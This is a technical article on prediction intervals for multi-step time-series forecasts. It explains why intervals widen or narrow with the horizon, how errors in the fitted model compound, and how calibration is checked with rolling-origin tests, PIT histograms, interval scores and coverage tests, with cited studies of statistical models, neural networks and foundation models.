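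Exponential smoothing, a method common in business forecasting, uses one smoothed level as the forecast for every future step. After each observation, it moves the level by a fraction α of the latest one-step error. Chatfield gives the variance as

V(h) = [1 + (h − 1)α²]s²

Each innovation shifts all later values by α times its size, so the interval never stops widening, though it widens slowly when α is small. Fifteen steps ahead, the standard deviation is 1.25 for α = 0.2 and 2.12 for α = 0.5, again with s = 1. At α = 1 the formula becomes that of the random walk.

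An innovation can also have a very short effect. Hitchcock's *STAT 520* describes the MA(1) model, in which an innovation affects only its own step and the next one, where it is multiplied by a constant θ. The forecast error variance rises from s² at the first step to s²(1 + θ²) at the second and then stays there, so a correct interval stops widening after the second step.

### Errors in the fitted rule

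These formulas assume that the forecaster knows f. Errors in a fitted rule recur at every step and don't cancel, so their effect can grow much faster with the horizon than the effect of innovations, which partly cancel.

A random walk with drift shows this most simply. Each step adds a constant, the drift, and an innovation. The forecaster estimates the drift as the average of the last n steps, and this estimate has a variance of s²/n. The forecast for horizon h adds the estimated drift h times, so the error in it grows to h times its size and its variance to h²s²/n. The innovations contribute h·s², which gives a total of

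V(h) = s²h(1 + h/n)

The table shows the coverage of 80% intervals that leave out the second term.

| Steps ahead | Drift estimated from 30 steps | Drift estimated from 120 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79% | 80% |
| 5 | 76% | 79% |
| 15 | 70% | 77% |
| 30 | 64% | 75% |

Leaving out the uncertainty of the drift hardly matters at the first step, so a test of one-step intervals would not reveal the omission. According to R-bloggers' *Prediction intervals too narrow*, two functions in the same R package can fit this model, but rwf includes the drift's uncertainty in its intervals and Arima ignores it. A longer record helps estimate the drift only if the drift stays constant. Nau, in *Notes on the random walk model*, warns that a drift that is very small compared with the typical step, as in stock prices, is very hard to estimate from any finite history.

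Estimation error behaves differently in an AR(1). If the latest value lies y above the long-run mean, the forecast for horizon h lies φ^h·y above it. A small error in φ changes this forecast by about h·φ^(h−1)·y times the error. Averaged over possible starting values, the extra variance is

s²h²φ^(2(h−1)) / n

With φ = 0.9, s = 1 and n = 30, this term is 0.03 at the first step, peaks at 0.50 after nine or ten steps, and falls to 0.39 at step 15. The corresponding term for the random walk with drift is 7.5 at step 15. The AR(1) term eventually shrinks because a distant forecast is close to the mean whatever the estimate of φ.

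This calculation assumes the mean is known. An error in the estimated mean doesn't shrink as the horizon grows, and it can be large when the series is persistent. The average of 30 observations from this AR(1) typically misses the true mean by about 1.5, or two-thirds of the series' standard deviation.

In *Epistemic Error Decomposition for Multi-step Time Series Forecasting*, Green, Day and colleagues (2025) derive a general version of the AR(1) term. They show that the estimation variance of a recursive forecast is approximately its one-step estimation variance multiplied by an amplification factor, which depends on how strongly the h-step forecast rule responds to small changes in the one-step parameters. For the AR(1) above, the factor is h²φ^(2(h−1)), or 11.8 at step 15 with φ = 0.9. With φ = 0.5 it never exceeds 1, so recursion adds no estimation variance beyond the first step's.

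In simulations of linear series with two lagged values, this approximation matched the measured estimation variance almost perfectly when measurement noise was minimal. The match worsened as the noise grew, because the noise biased the fitted coefficients. Green and colleagues also trained small neural networks with 50 random seeds on ETTm1, a public benchmark of electricity-transformer readings, and forecast two steps ahead. The recursive networks had lower average errors than the direct ones but varied more between seeds. The experiment did not measure how much of this variation came from the amplification factor.

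Snyder, Ord and Koehler (1997), in *Prediction Intervals for ARIMA Models*, measured how much estimation error reduces coverage in a model with several parameters. They simulated series with a level, a trend and a seasonal pattern, and forecast them with the matching method. They compared "plug-in" intervals, which treat the estimated parameters as exact, with intervals from simulations that vary the parameters according to their estimated uncertainty. The table gives coverage as a percentage of the nominal level, averaged over 90%, 95% and 99% intervals for quarterly series.

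| Quarterly series | Plug-in | Parameters redrawn |
|---|---|---|
| 1 quarter ahead | 88% | 97% |
| 4 quarters ahead | 82% | 91% |
| 8 quarters ahead | 78% | 88% |
| 16 observations, all horizons | 68% | 89% |
| 72 observations, all horizons | 92% | 95% |

Redrawing the parameters closed more than half of the coverage shortfall one quarter ahead and somewhat less than half eight quarters ahead. It helped most with the shortest series, which fits Chatfield's view that parameter uncertainty matters most when there are fewer than about 50 observations.

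Monthly series did not show the same steady decline. Plug-in intervals had 82% of their nominal coverage one month ahead, 77% at six months and 88% at 24 months. The average rose at 24 months because some intervals were much too wide, while others still contained too few outcomes. At that horizon, 22% of the intervals contained every simulated outcome, compared with none at one month.

### Networks with the wrong slope

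A weather or fluid model predicts many values at once, so it has a slope for every pair of input and output. These slopes form a matrix called the Jacobian. In *Eigenanalysis framework for autoregressive neural emulators of multi-scale chaotic dynamics*, Ainslie, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2026) use it to write the recursion for neural networks, in which the error after each step is a new one-step error plus the Jacobian times the previous error. The size of the Jacobian's largest eigenvalue takes the place of *a*. It is the factor by which errors grow per step in the direction that grows fastest in the long run.

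Researchers trained 29 networks on the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, a standard test case for chaotic waves. The equation has no random shocks, so the errors came from the networks, and the chaos magnified them. Two of the networks output the next state directly. The other 27 estimated a rate of change, which a numerical integrator used to compute the next state. This approach kept the eigenvalues of those 27 networks close to 1.

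The errors of the 27 networks at first grew in proportion to the number of steps, not its square root, because their one-step errors hardly changed from one short step to the next and so added up like an error in the drift. If the one-step error is constant and the growth factor is a, the error after k steps is the one-step error times (a^k − 1)/(a − 1). For a = 1.05, close to the values for the other two networks, the error after 100 steps is 2,610 times the one-step error. The actual errors could not grow that far, and they reached the level expected for unrelated states within a few tens to a few hundreds of steps.

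The two networks magnified small errors at rates of 48 and 60 per unit of time, compared with at most 0.34 for the others and about 0.1 for the equation itself. Their rapid error growth therefore came mostly from the fitted rule rather than the equation. If an ensemble of slightly different starting states were run through one of these networks, its members would separate at the network's rate, and their spread would soon be much wider than the real uncertainty.

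Forecast errors depend on more than the largest eigenvalue. Ainslie and colleagues compared two networks that both had a largest eigenvalue of 1.0002, and one had visibly smaller errors early in the forecast. That network made smaller errors at each step, and its errors pointed mostly in directions that the Jacobian stretched less.

The recursion also assumes that a and s² stay the same from step to step, which is often false for neural networks. *Beyond One-Step Accuracy* (2026) studies networks that predict the results of actions from a compressed representation of images, and finds that the most one step can amplify an error varies substantially with the current state. *Exposure Bias as Epistemic Underidentification in Recursive Forecasting* (2026) adds that a network's own predictions can lead it to inputs unlike any in its training data. One-step training did not determine how the network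 should behave on those inputs, so at later steps it can make new errors that could not be predicted from its one-step errors.

### Intervals that narrow, lean or split

A correct interval can narrow with the horizon, because both a and s² can change from step to step. Suppose a series has a slope of 0.5 and is in a volatile period, so the next innovation has a standard deviation of 2 and later ones have a standard deviation of 1. The forecast error variances are 4, then 0.25 × 4 + 1 = 2, then 0.25 × 2 + 1 = 1.5. The standard deviation of the forecast error falls from 2.00 to 1.41 and then 1.22, because each step removes more of the old variance than the new innovation adds.

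Seasons have a similar effect. In the multiplicative Holt-Winters method, a seasonal factor multiplies the underlying level and therefore the uncertainty about it. Chatfield reports that the method's intervals tend to be wider near a seasonal peak and need not widen steadily. If December has a factor of 1.5 and February a factor of 0.8, February's interval can be narrower than December's, even though February is two months further away.

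How fast errors grow also depends on the state of the system. Smith mapped how long a tiny error takes to double in the Lorenz system, a standard three-equation example of chaos. The doubling time ranged from less than one unit of time to more than eight, depending on the starting point. Intervals based on the average growth rate would therefore be too wide from some starting points and too narrow from others.

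Smith's "baker's apprentice" maps are a more extreme case. In one of them, a single step multiplies errors by 65,536 for a sixteenth of all starting points and increases them by only 7% for the rest. The long-run average is slightly more than a doubling per step, which is far from the growth rate in either group. For most starting points, this map is easier to predict over one step than the ordinary baker's map, although its average growth rate is higher.

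A curved f also changes the shape of the distribution. Suppose the next value has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 3, and the rule for the following step is f(y) = y²/10. An outcome of 10 leads to 10, 7 leads to 4.9, and 13 leads to 16.9. Equal errors at the first step become a shortfall of 5.1 or an excess of 6.9 at the second. An interval that extends equally far on both sides of the forecast would be wrong for this distribution, whatever its width.

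The forecast itself also shifts. Feeding the mean of 10 into f gives 10, but the mean of y²/10 is (10² + 3²)/10 = 10.9. The mean rises because f raises the high outcomes by more than it lowers the low ones. Wu and Politis point out that iterating a one-step forecast gives the best estimate of the mean for linear models but generally not for nonlinear ones, even if the forecaster knows f exactly. Their bootstrap therefore takes its forecast from simulated paths.

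If f has a sharp threshold, the forecast distribution can have two separate peaks. For example, a system might move to about +5 if its value is positive and to about −5 if it is negative, with innovations of standard deviation 1. If the forecast for the next step is 0, the outcome two steps ahead is about equally likely to be near +5 or −5 and almost never near 0. The 80% interval between the 10% and 90% quantiles runs from −5.8 to +5.8, but outcomes are rare across most of it. Two ranges, from −6.3 to −3.7 and from 3.7 to 6.3, also contain 80% of outcomes, with less than half the total width. Chatfield suggests calling such a pair a forecast region rather than an interval.

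### Why the shape is not evidence of calibration

How fast intervals should widen depends on the process and on how well the forecaster has estimated it, but how fast they widen in simulated sample paths depends on the fitted rule and the innovations the forecaster chose to simulate. Intervals can therefore widen at the wrong rate and still look plausible. Nau notes that intervals from a random walk model widen very rapidly, those from a simple trend line widen slowly, and those from a constant-mean model stay the same width. A forecaster could fit all three models to one series and get three different shapes, at most one of which would be right.

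Chatfield warns against a popular shortcut that multiplies the one-step variance by the horizon for any model, which is correct only for a random walk. For an AR(1) with a slope of 0.9, 80% intervals computed this way contain 97% of outcomes 15 steps ahead, while intervals kept at the one-step width contain 43%. For a random walk with drift estimated from 30 steps, 80% intervals that widen with the square root of the horizon contain 70% of outcomes 15 steps ahead. For independent values around a known mean, 80% intervals of constant width contain exactly 80% of outcomes.

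Chatfield notes that a forecaster can estimate a separate standard deviation from past errors at each horizon, but that these estimates are unreliable for short series and long horizons. They may fall from one horizon to the next by chance, so he suggests smoothing them, perhaps by averaging the estimates at neighbouring horizons.

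## How is an interval's calibration checked against held-out outcomes?

To check whether intervals have the right coverage, a forecaster must compare them with outcomes held out from model fitting. Fitted residuals are a poor substitute because they tend to be too small and usually measure only one-step errors.

### Forecasting from past origins

The standard test is rolling-origin evaluation, which repeats the forecast from several moments in the past:

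1. Choose a past moment as the forecast origin.
2. Fit the model using only data from before that moment, and use the same data for every other choice, such as how long to train a network.
3. Compute intervals for all horizons.
4. For each horizon, record whether the outcome fell inside the interval, below it or above it.
5. Move to another origin and repeat.
6. Calculate coverage at each horizon across all origins and series.

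The held-out outcomes must not influence how the model is trained. In *Anticipating Continued Global Fertility Decline via Neural Forecasting*, Ciganda, Morini and colleagues (2026) trained a recurrent network on the histories of 230 countries and territories and forecast births per woman up to 15 years ahead from three origins (1995, 2000 and 2006). To decide how long to train, they set aside the last ten years before each origin and found how many passes through the earlier data gave the best forecasts of those ten years. They then trained a new network for that many passes on all the data up to the origin, so the outcomes after the origin did not influence the choice.

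Leakage occurs when information from the test period reaches the model. Interpolation can cause it in a way that is easy to miss. If a country has fertility estimates for 1990 and 1998 only, drawing a straight line between them gives a value for 1994 that depends partly on 1998. Ciganda and colleagues excluded a few populations from the validation step for this reason. They also left interpolated values out of the scoring, since a forecaster shouldn't get credit for predicting a line drawn afterwards. A stricter test would use the figures as they stood at each forecast origin, before statistical offices revised them.

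Leakage is harder to rule out with pretrained models because their training data may include the test series. Adler and colleagues tested five foundation models on six data sets and believe that most of these were not in the models' training data, but two of the models had been trained on the M5 shopping data. A forecaster can also cause leakage by trying twenty ways of making intervals and reporting the one with the best coverage. The test outcomes were then used to choose the method, so checking it requires fresh outcomes.

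### Misses above and below

An 80% interval between the 10% and 90% quantiles should have a tenth of outcomes below it and a tenth above. Coverage alone doesn't show whether outcomes are split this way. If forecasts are too low by half a standard deviation and the intervals are 12% too wide, coverage is still 80%, but 17% of outcomes lie above the interval and only 3% below. A sales manager who stocked enough to meet demand at the top of the interval would run out almost twice as often as expected.

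Adler and colleagues therefore use two measures. The first compares the share of outcomes below each predicted quantile with that quantile's nominal level. The second, a signed error, subtracts an interval's actual coverage from its nominal coverage, so a positive value means overconfidence. In the example above, the 80% interval has a signed error of zero, but the 10% and 90% quantiles are each off by 7 percentage points.

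### The transform histogram

A forecaster with a full distribution for each outcome can check all its intervals together. The probability integral transform of an outcome y is

z = F(y)

where F(y) is the probability that the forecast gave to values no higher than y. In the worked example, the one-step forecast was 63 with a standard deviation of 6, and the outcome was 67, so z is 0.75. With sample paths, z is approximately the share of paths that lie below the outcome. *Evaluating the Calibration of Multi-Step-Ahead Density Forecasts Using Raw Moments* (2012) traces the idea to work by Rosenblatt in 1952.

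If the forecasts are calibrated, z is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so a histogram of many z values is flat. An outcome lies inside the 80% interval when z is between 0.1 and 0.9, so the two outer bars of a ten-bar histogram contain the misses. The table shows how different faults change the bars when forecasts and outcomes are both normally distributed.

| Forecast distributions | Lowest bar | Each middle bar | Highest bar | Coverage of 80% intervals |
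|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 10% | 10% | 10% | 80% |
| Standard deviation a third too small | 20% | 7% | 20% | 61% |
| Standard deviation 50% too large | 3% | 15% | 3% | 95% |
| Centre half a standard deviation too low | 4% | 8–9% | 22% | 75% |

Overconfident forecasts give a U-shaped histogram, underconfident ones give a hump, and forecasts that are too low or too high give a slope. For ensembles, forecasters often plot the rank of the outcome among the runs instead. The documentation for `scores`, a forecast-checking library, describes these rank histograms as closely related to transform histograms, and their shapes mean the same thing.

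Forecasts with the right spread can also produce a U-shaped histogram if they are one standard deviation too high every summer and one too low every winter. Over the year, the outer bars each hold 20% of outcomes and the middle bars 6%, nearly the same as for the overconfident forecasts in the table. Widening the intervals would bring the yearly coverage to 80%, but correcting the seasonal error is the better remedy. Separate histograms for summer and winter would reveal this error because they would slope in opposite directions.

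A flat histogram can also hide a fault. Diebold, Gunther and Tay (1997), in *Evaluating Density Forecasts*, simulated 8,000 values of a series that resembled financial returns, with calm and volatile periods. They used the first half to fit forecasts and the second half to test them. One forecast was always the distribution of the first 4,000 values, regardless of current volatility. Its histogram was almost perfectly flat. But its intervals were too narrow in volatile periods, when its z values were close to 0 or 1 for long stretches, and too wide in calm periods, when they stayed close to 0.5.

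Diebold and colleagues found this pattern by plotting autocorrelations, which measure how strongly each z value is related to earlier ones. The changes in volatility showed most clearly in the autocorrelations of the z values' squared distances from their average. Another forecaster modelled the volatility well but assumed normal innovations when the real ones had heavier tails. In that case the autocorrelations disappeared, and the histogram was slightly uneven, with small peaks at both ends and a hump in the middle. A forecaster needs both the autocorrelation plot and the histogram, since each showed a fault that the other did not.

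A recursive forecast needs a separate histogram for each horizon. When the test set is small, the bars will be uneven by chance. With 40 outcomes and ten bars, each bar should hold four outcomes on average, but counts between two and six are ordinary even if the forecasts are perfectly calibrated.

### Scores that combine width and misses

To compare two forecasters, it helps to have one number that penalises both wide intervals and misses. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, propose the interval score, also known as the Winkler score. For an interval from l to u with nominal level 1 − α, it is

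(u − l) + (2/α) × (distance from the outcome to the nearest end of the interval, if the outcome is outside)

Lower scores are better. For an 80% interval, α is 0.2, so each unit by which the outcome misses the interval adds as much to the score as ten extra units of width.

The one-step interval in the worked example ran from 55.3 to 70.7 and contained the outcome, 67, so its score is its width, 15.4. An outcome of 72 would have been 1.3 above the upper limit, giving a score of 15.4 + 10 × 1.3 = 28.4.

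A single score means little. A forecaster who halved this interval, to between 59.15 and 66.85, would have missed the outcome by 0.15 and scored 7.7 + 1.5 = 9.2, which is better than the correct interval's 15.4. The advantage disappears over many forecasts:

| Interval | Coverage | Average interval score |
|---|---|---|
| Half the correct width | 48% | 26.6 |
| Correct width | 80% | 21.1 |
| Twice the correct width | 99% | 31.0 |

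The interval score is proper, which means forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the quantiles they believe. Coverage is not proper, because a forecaster rewarded for 80% coverage could reach it by giving an enormous interval four times out of five and a tiny one the fifth time.

The continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, judges a whole distribution instead of one interval. For a set of runs, it can be calculated as

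CRPS = (average distance between a run and the outcome) − ½ × (average distance between two runs)

where the second average also pairs each run with itself. Two runs of 60 and 70 and an outcome of 67 give an average distance from the outcome of 5 and an average distance between runs of 5, so the CRPS is 5 − 2.5 = 2.5. If all the runs are identical, the second term is zero and the CRPS is the absolute error of a single forecast. Gneiting and Raftery recommend it partly for this reason, since it puts forecasts with and without uncertainty on the same scale.

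Neither score measures calibration alone. The ideal and climatological forecasters described earlier were both calibrated, but the outcomes had a standard deviation of 1 around the ideal forecaster's centre and 1.41 around the climatological forecaster's. Their 80% intervals have average interval scores of 3.51 and 4.96. If the ideal forecaster halved the width of every interval, its coverage would fall to 48%, but its score of 4.44 would still be better than the climatological forecaster's, because its intervals are centred closer to the outcomes on average.

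This confusion arises with real data too. Adler and colleagues compared models on blood-glucose readings using weighted quantile loss, a common stand-in for the CRPS. The loss closely tracked the accuracy of the central forecasts. It ranked ARIMA, a classical statistical model, as the best calibrated, but the direct measure of calibration did not. A good score is evidence that a forecast is useful, but a claim about coverage requires measuring coverage directly.

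Scores also depend on how predictable the outcomes are. Gneiting and Raftery warn that scores are directly comparable only if the forecasters faced the same situations. For a random walk, even an ideal forecaster's interval score is four times as high at step 16 as at step 1, although coverage is perfect at both. An average over horizons therefore mostly reflects the distant ones.

Diebold and colleagues proved that no score can rank every pair of wrong distributions in a way that suits all users. A distribution with the right centre and too much spread may be better for someone who needs the average outcome, while one with the right spread and the wrong centre may be better for someone who needs to know about large values. Only the correct distribution is at least as good for every user as any other based on the same information.

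### What an average over horizons hides

Many evaluations combine all horizons into one calibration figure, which allows errors at different horizons to cancel. Suppose that 95% of outcomes fall below the forecast's 90% quantile one step ahead and 85% do so two steps ahead. The average is exactly 90%, although the quantile is wrong by 5 percentage points at both horizons.

*Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* defines two measures that separate these cases. For horizon h and quantile level τ, let

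r(h, τ) = (share of outcomes at or below the predicted τ quantile) − τ

The pooled calibration error averages r over horizons, takes the absolute value, and then averages over the levels. The horizon-wise calibration error takes the absolute value before averaging over horizons, so errors in opposite directions can't cancel. The horizon gap is the difference between the two errors. In the two-step example, for this one quantile, the pooled error is 0, and the horizon-wise error and the gap are each 5 points.

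The study, from November 2026, tested 14 foundation models on 55 dataset configurations, each a combination of a dataset and a sampling frequency, without retraining the models on the test series. The table gives the errors for five of the models before any correction, in percentage points, averaged over the 55 configurations. The errors are based on nine quantiles, from 10% to 90%.

| Model | Pooled error | Horizon-wise error | Error at the worst horizon |
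|---|---|---|---|
| Moirai-Large | 4.8 | 7.8 | 15.8 |
| TiRex | 5.0 | 8.0 | 14.9 |
| Chronos-2 | 6.4 | 9.2 | 16.5 |
| Chronos-T5-Base | 10.2 | 12.4 | 19.4 |
| Sundial | 14.7 | 16.8 | 24.1 |

Calibration error was on average about 40% larger when measured separately at each horizon than when pooled across horizons. Sundial had the largest errors but one of the smallest gaps between the two measures, because it was usually wrong in the same direction at every horizon. Its 80% intervals contained only 40% of outcomes. Using 500 sample paths instead of 100 hardly changed its calibration error, so the miscalibration was not due to too few paths.

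Part of any measured gap is noise. Even if the true coverage is the same at all horizons, the measured coverage varies by chance, and these variations don't cancel out because the gap uses absolute differences. To test for this, the study adjusted the results so that all horizons had equal coverage, then repeatedly resampled whole series. In 82% of the cases tested, the actual gap was larger than chance would plausibly produce.

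The most striking case was Moirai-Small's forecasts of hourly traffic speeds. They looked almost perfectly calibrated when pooled, with an error of 0.8 points, but their horizon-wise error was 9.8 points. At some of the 48 horizons, the share of outcomes below a quantile differed from its nominal level by up to 38 points. The errors rose and fell with the time of day being forecast, rather than growing steadily with the horizon. When every forecast starts at the same hour, the effects of horizon and time of day can't be separated, so a rolling-origin test of hourly data should start forecasts at different hours.

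These results come from the benchmark's short-term tasks. For 21 configurations that also had longer tasks, the average horizon gap rose from 1.7 points on tasks averaging 49 steps to 4.7 points on tasks averaging 737. The study does not show how much of this came from feeding predictions back. Chronos-T5 draws each value and feeds it back, but many of the other models output several steps or the entire forecast in one pass. Coverage can be uneven across horizons even without recursion.

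In their earlier study, Adler and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion, finding that foundation models were generally well calibrated, with pooled errors near or below 5 points on most data sets. The results are compatible, since Chronos-Bolt and TiRex, which appear in both studies, also had pooled errors of about 5 points in the larger one. The conclusions differ mainly because the studies included different models and differed in whether they let errors at different horizons cancel.

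### Calibration at high and low predictions

Errors can cancel within a single horizon too. Too many outcomes might fall below a model's intervals when it predicts high values, and too few when it predicts low ones. Calibration conditional on the predicted value is a stricter requirement. Among all forecasts with a similar 10% quantile, about 10% of outcomes should fall below that quantile, whether it is high or low.

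In two examples from the 14-model study, the usual measures looked good despite miscalibration in extreme predictions. When Moirai-Small predicted peaks in air pollution, 27% of outcomes fell below its 10% quantile. When Chronos-T5-Small predicted congested traffic, 29% of speeds exceeded its 90% quantile. The predicted pollution was too high and the predicted traffic was too slow. Other predictions erred in the opposite direction, so the errors largely cancelled out in the average. But people probably most want to rely on forecasts of pollution peaks and traffic jams.

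The study fitted a curve relating the predicted quantile to the share of outcomes below it. The curve could rise or stay level but not fall, so it would detect forecasts that are too extreme but could miss other patterns. A fitted curve shows some variation even in pure noise. After allowing for that, the share of outcomes below the quantile varied with the predicted value more than chance would explain in 65% of the cases tested.

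Calibration measures can be misleading when many values in the data are identical. Solar power is always zero at night, so a perfect forecast has all its quantiles at zero. All outcomes are then at or below the 10% quantile, when only 10% should be, so the measured calibration error is 90 points even though the forecast cannot be improved.

### How much evidence a test holds

A coverage figure from a small test is very uncertain. If 80% intervals are correct and the n outcomes are independent, the measured coverage has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2/n). For 40 outcomes this is 6.3 percentage points, so a measured coverage of 70% would not be strong evidence against the intervals. A conventional test at the 5% level needs about 530 independent outcomes to have an 80% chance of detecting that true coverage is 75% instead of 80%.

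Forecast outcomes are rarely independent. Give each outcome an indicator of 1 if it fell inside its interval and 0 if it did not, and suppose that every pair of indicators has a correlation of ρ. The standard error is then multiplied by

√(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With 40 outcomes and ρ = 0.3, the standard error rises from 6.3 to about 22 points, and the outcomes contain as much information about coverage as three independent ones. Even with 4,000 outcomes of the same kind, the standard error would still be about 22 points. Such correlation could arise if the 40 outcomes were the incomes of 40 countries in one year, and a worldwide recession pushed most of them below their intervals.

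If the forecast errors are normal and the 80% intervals are correct, the errors must have a correlation of about 0.67 for the indicators to have a correlation of 0.3. Errors with a correlation of 0.3 give indicators with a correlation of only 0.06. Even then, the standard error for 40 outcomes is about 11 points, nearly twice the figure for independent outcomes.

Forecasts of one series from neighbouring origins are also related because the periods they cover overlap. Two 15-step forecasts that start one step apart share 14 of their 15 innovations, so a single large shock can cause a run of misses. A test period of 60 steps has room for 46 such forecasts, but only four that don't overlap. For a random walk, the 46 outcomes at step 15 carry about as much information about coverage as seven independent outcomes, so the coverage estimate has a standard error of about 15 percentage points.

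The fertility test has both kinds of dependence. Its 15-year forecasts from 1995 and 2000 share the innovations of 2001 to 2010, and those from 2000 and 2006 share the innovations of 2007 to 2015. Fertility may also rise or fall together in many countries. So the test has thousands of outcomes, but far fewer independent ones.

Resampling whole groups of related outcomes instead of single ones can give a more realistic standard error. The 14-model study resampled entire series, which preserves the dependence between origins and horizons within a series. This method assumes that different series are independent, so it would understate the uncertainty if a common shock affected all of them. Resampling origins instead would preserve the dependence between series, but it requires many origins that are far enough apart to be roughly independent.

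### Tests for the number and timing of misses

Formal tests ask whether chance could explain the difference between nominal and measured coverage. According to Christoffersen (1998), in *Evaluating interval forecasts*, most researchers had checked only the overall share of outcomes inside the intervals. He argued that this was not enough when the volatility of a series changes over time. Dumitrescu, Hurlin and Madkour (2011), in *Testing interval forecasts*, describe his three hypotheses:

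- Unconditional coverage: the overall probability of a miss is α, or 20% for an 80% interval.
- Independence: misses do not cluster, so an earlier miss does not change the probability of a later one.
- Conditional coverage: the probability of a miss is α at every step, given all earlier hits and misses. This requires both of the other properties.

Christoffersen's test of independence compares how often a miss follows a miss with how often it follows a hit. For example, a series of one-step forecasts might have 250 successive pairs. The earlier forecast missed in 50 pairs, and another miss followed in 20 of them. The earlier forecast was a hit in the other 200 pairs, and a miss followed in 30 of them. The overall miss rate is 50 out of 250, the intended 20%, so the intervals pass the test of unconditional coverage. But the miss rate is 40% after a miss and only 15% after a hit. The test measures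 how much better these two rates fit the sequence than a single rate of 20% does. The statistic is 13.8, far above the 3.84 needed to reject independence at the 5% level.

Because this test compares only neighbouring forecasts, it can fail to detect clusters that develop more slowly. Dumitrescu and colleagues instead divide the sequence into blocks and count the misses in each. A block of 25 forecasts with correct 80% intervals should have five misses on average, with a standard deviation of two. If misses cluster, more blocks than expected will have very few or very many. In simulations with a target miss rate of 5%, their test wrongly rejected correct intervals about as often as intended, even with 250 forecasts.

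These tests would reject correct intervals if applied unchanged to forecasts several steps ahead. The errors of h-step forecasts made less than h steps apart share innovations, so misses cluster even when the intervals are correct. Diebold and colleagues suggest splitting the forecasts into h groups, each containing the forecasts from every h-th origin. The forecasts within a group do not overlap, so the ordinary tests apply. The forecaster tests each group at a level of 5%/h and rejects the intervals if any group fails, which keeps the overall chance of a false alarm below 5%.

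This works for long records, such as the high-frequency financial data that Diebold and colleagues had in mind, but it has little power on short ones. With 60 origins and a horizon of 15, there are 15 groups of four forecasts, each tested at the 0.33% level. Correct 80% intervals would miss all four outcomes in a group with probability 0.16%, and at least three with probability 2.7%. The test could therefore reject overconfident intervals only if all four outcomes in some group were misses. *Evaluating the Calibration of Multi-Step-Ahead Density Forecasts Using Raw Moments* proposes a test built for multi-step forecasts, which compares moments of the z values, such as their mean, with those of a uniform distribution. The length of the record limits this test too, so a failure to reject intervals on a short record is only weak evidence that they are calibrated.

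### Coverage of the whole path

All these checks measure pointwise coverage, which treats each horizon separately. Whole-path coverage, the chance that every outcome falls inside its interval, is lower, as in Chatfield's example of twelve monthly sales forecasts. If misses at 15 horizons were independent, a set of correct 80% intervals would contain all 15 outcomes with probability

0.8¹⁵ = 0.035

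or 3.5%. Because errors at different horizons are related, the true figure is usually higher, but it can't exceed 80%, the probability that any one interval holds.

A band that contains the whole path 80% of the time has to be wider than a set of pointwise 80% intervals. If the errors are normal and independent, each interval needs a nominal level of 98.5%, which makes it 90% wider. A level of 98.7% is enough under any dependence between steps, because the 15 probabilities of a miss then add up to no more than 20%. A forecaster with sample paths can often use a narrower band, by widening the pointwise intervals by a common factor until 80% of the simulated paths lie entirely inside. The coverage of this band depends on how well the simulation reproduces the relation between steps, which pointwise tests do not check.

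Testing a band meant to contain the whole path takes more data than testing pointwise intervals. A 15-step forecast gives 15 outcomes for pointwise coverage, one at each horizon, but only one hit or miss for the whole path. The 14-model study checked each horizon separately and left joint calibration across time to future work.

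## Why does coverage often fall at long horizons, and when is it too high?

An interval's coverage depends on how wide it is compared with the actual forecast errors, and on whether it has the right centre. Suppose the errors at some horizon are normal with standard deviation σ, the forecast is too low by b on average, and the interval extends k on either side of it. Its coverage is then

Φ((k − b)/σ) − Φ((−k − b)/σ)

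where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal value lies below x. With b = 0 and k = 1.28σ, this is 80%. Coverage falls with the horizon if the errors grow faster than the interval, or if the bias b grows relative to both. It rises if the interval widens faster than the errors grow. A mistake that makes the intervals 20% too narrow at every horizon lowers coverage by the same amount at all of them, so a decline needs a mistake that compounds.

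### Residuals that are too small

An overfitted network's residuals are smaller than the innovations, and its errors on new data are larger. In Chatfield and Faraway's networks for airline passenger numbers, the standard deviation of one-step errors was typically about twice as large on test data as on training data. The ratio was larger for networks with more parameters, which fitted the training data better and forecast worse. If training residuals were half the size of the real errors, an 80% interval built from them for the next step would contain only 48% of outcomes.

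The simulation draws from these small residuals at every step. In a linear recursion, that alone would narrow the intervals by the same proportion at every horizon, so coverage would be low but steady. Coverage falls with the horizon because overfitting also causes errors in the fitted rule, and the recursion can apply the same error many times.

Suppose the series is a random walk whose innovations have a standard deviation of 1. An overfitted network has residuals with a standard deviation of 0.8, and its rule adds the same error at every step. Across possible training sets, that error has a standard deviation of 0.5. At step h, the simulated variance is 0.64h, but the actual error variance is h + 0.25h². A nominal 80% interval contains 64% of outcomes at step 1 and 36% at step 15.

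Replacing the training residuals with one-step errors from held-out data would bring coverage to 80% at step 1 but only to 49% at step 15, because the simulation would still treat a constant error as independent noise that partly cancels across steps.

### Misjudged persistence

A small error in the estimated persistence of a series also has little effect on coverage at short horizons. Suppose the true process is an AR(1) with a slope of 0.95, and the forecaster uses 0.90 but knows the spread of the innovations. The table gives the coverage of 80% intervals from two starting points.

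| Steps ahead | Series starts at its mean | Series starts two standard deviations above its mean |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 78% |
| 5 | 76% | 68% |
| 15 | 69% | 61% |
| 30 | 65% | 62% |

When the forecast starts at the mean, it is centred correctly, and coverage falls only because the wrong slope makes the effects of old innovations fade too quickly, which leaves the interval too narrow. When it starts far above the mean, the forecast also returns to the mean too fast, so most of the misses lie above the interval. A one-step test would probably not reveal this, since the wrong slope raises the typical one-step error by only 1.3%.

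Mistakes in this direction are common in short records. When a forecaster estimates both the mean and the slope φ of an AR(1) from n observations, the estimated slope is too low by about (1 + 3φ)/n on average. For a true slope of 0.95 and 77 observations, the average estimate is about 0.90, as in the table.

The choice of model can affect interval width more than the estimate of a slope does. Chatfield describes a series for which two models were about equally plausible. One assumed that the series returned to a long-run mean. The other did not, and it gave much wider intervals, a difference far larger than the effect of parameter uncertainty. Both forecasts were poor because the series had risen sharply, and perhaps unforeseeably, near the end of the record, but Chatfield considered the wider intervals more realistic.

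Chudý, Karmakar and Wu (2019), in *Long-term prediction intervals of economic time series*, compared methods that differ in what they assume about persistence. Using daily interest rates on three-month US Treasury bills from 1954 to 2015, they fitted each method to 260 days at a time and forecast the average over the next 20 to 130 days. One method assumed that the effects of a shock die out quickly. Its 90% intervals contained 64% of outcomes at 20 days and only 25% at 130 days. A Bayesian version, which allowed for many possible degrees of persistence, had 90% coverage at 20 days and 72% at 130 days.

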